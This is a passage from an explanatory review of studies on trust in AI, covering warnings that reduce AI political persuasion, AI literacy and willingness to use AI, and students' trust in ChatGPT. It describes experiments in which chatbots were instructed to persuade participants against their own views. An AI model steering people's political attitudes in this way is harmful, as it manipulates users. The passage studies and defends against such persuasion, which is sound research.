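Spearing and colleagues suggest that the passage made people suspicious, but that they knew too little economics to find the article's flaws. Distrust of AI may therefore protect people mainly when they know the topic well enough to act on that distrust. The experiments did not test this directly, because the researchers chose a theory that most participants had heard of but did not know in detail. The passage may also have had a modest effect that the second experiment was too small to confirm.

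### Lowering influence without lowering trust

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found almost the reverse. Before talking with an AI about politics, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present information selectively, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. The AI then argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale.

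In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale (p = .001). In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points (p = .053), and a version that also revealed which side the AI would take reduced it by 3.50 points (p = .046).

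Across both experiments, the warnings cut persuasion by an estimated 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). The average reduction was small in points, at 2.06, because the AI did not change attitudes much on some topics even without a warning. General trust in AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, which could be due to chance (p = .28).

Earlier warnings mostly had smaller effects. Accusing ChatGPT of favouring the other party reduced persuasion by about a quarter, and telling conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. Orchinik and Rand note that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. The wording may also matter, because people may take "AI makes mistakes" as a reason to check a surprising figure, but "somebody may have told this AI to manipulate you" as a reason to doubt the whole argument.

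General trust in AI and an AI's influence on people can therefore change separately, at least over a few minutes. This makes it less certain that general trust causes some people to be more easily influenced by an AI, even though the two are correlated.

### More discerning, or only more resistant

A reduction in persuasion is good only if people reject misleading arguments and not accurate ones. Suppose half the arguments people see are misleading, and that without a warning every argument moves them by 10 points. Average persuasion would fall by 50% if a warning halved the effect of every argument, making people more resistant to truth and falsehood alike. It would fall by the same amount if the warning removed only the effect of misleading arguments, making people more discerning.

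Orchinik and Rand did not compare accurate arguments with misleading ones, so they cannot tell these possibilities apart. They take the stable level of trust as a sign that the warning worked at least partly as intended, without making people suspicious of AI in general. But the trust question was about generative AI overall, so people could have given the same answer as before while resisting everything this chatbot told them.

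Other results give little sign that people judged the arguments more carefully. The reduction did not differ detectably between factual and emotional appeals or across political questions, though the estimates for individual questions were imprecise. Telling people which side the AI would take had no measurable additional effect (p = .86), perhaps because they could see this once the conversation began.

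Participants were right to be wary of this AI, since the researchers had instructed it to persuade them. It is sensible to discount an advocate's claims even without being able to judge them. But an ordinary chatbot may have no such instructions, and the same warning could then make people ignore good information. To test whether the warning helps people tell accurate arguments from misleading ones, researchers could give it to half the participants and, within each half, have the AI argue accurately with some people and misleadingly with the rest. If the warning improved judgment, it would weaken the effect of the misleading arguments more than that of the accurate ones.

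### Knowing how AI works

Knowledge about AI differs from both topic knowledge and trust in AI. A programmer may understand language models but know nothing about vaccines. Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more eager to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) surveyed four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, and between 64% and 74% of each group predicted this.

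In their own studies, Tully and colleagues mostly found the opposite, that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. They measured AI literacy, or what people actually know about AI, with multiple-choice tests in six studies and with national statistics on AI skills in a seventh. In a study of 234 students, willingness to use a chatbot for writing assignments was 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale for each additional correct answer on a 25-question test. A student who got ten fewer answers right was therefore about half a point more willing. People with lower AI literacy also reported using AI more often over the previous six months.

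The researchers suggest that AI seems magical to people who do not understand it. Someone who knows little about AI may think that a program needs a sense of humour to predict which jokes people will laugh at, and feel awe when it succeeds, while someone who knows more will see pattern matching. In line with this, the relationship reversed for tasks that do not seem to require human qualities: more AI-literate people were keener to use AI for them. However, the studies are correlational, because the researchers did not experimentally vary either literacy or the sense of magic.

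Wanting to use AI is also different from believing what it writes. In one of the studies, people with lower AI literacy were more eager to use AI even though they considered it less capable and feared it more. If people believe AI's answers more when they think it is capable, those with higher AI literacy might believe them more readily. Looking up a fact may also seem to require fewer human qualities than writing a poem, so the reversed pattern, in which people with higher AI literacy are more eager to use AI, could apply.

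There is less evidence on trust itself. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less than the others did (an average of 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.35; p = .049). But this understanding was self-reported. Computer science students, who had relevant training, did not differ significantly in trust from students in other fields (3.29 and 3.11, p = .31).

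Using AI seems to relate to trust differently than understanding it does. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than those who used it less often (3.43 and 2.85, p = .001). Good experiences may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted ChatGPT may have used it more. Frequent users did not necessarily learn where ChatGPT fails. Trust in its ability to supply references, a known weakness, was more closely related to overall trust than trust in it for any other task in the survey. One student of biomedical AI did learn of this weakness by looking up references ChatGPT had given and finding that they did not exist.

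None of these studies assigned people to learn about AI, so they cannot show that learning about it changes trust. Spearing and colleagues came closer by giving randomly chosen readers a passage that explained how language models come to make errors. Those readers then trusted AI less, but the passage covered only AI's faults. A fuller lesson might lower people's trust in a chatbot's references and raise their trust in its summaries. A single rating of trust in AI would not show these separate changes.
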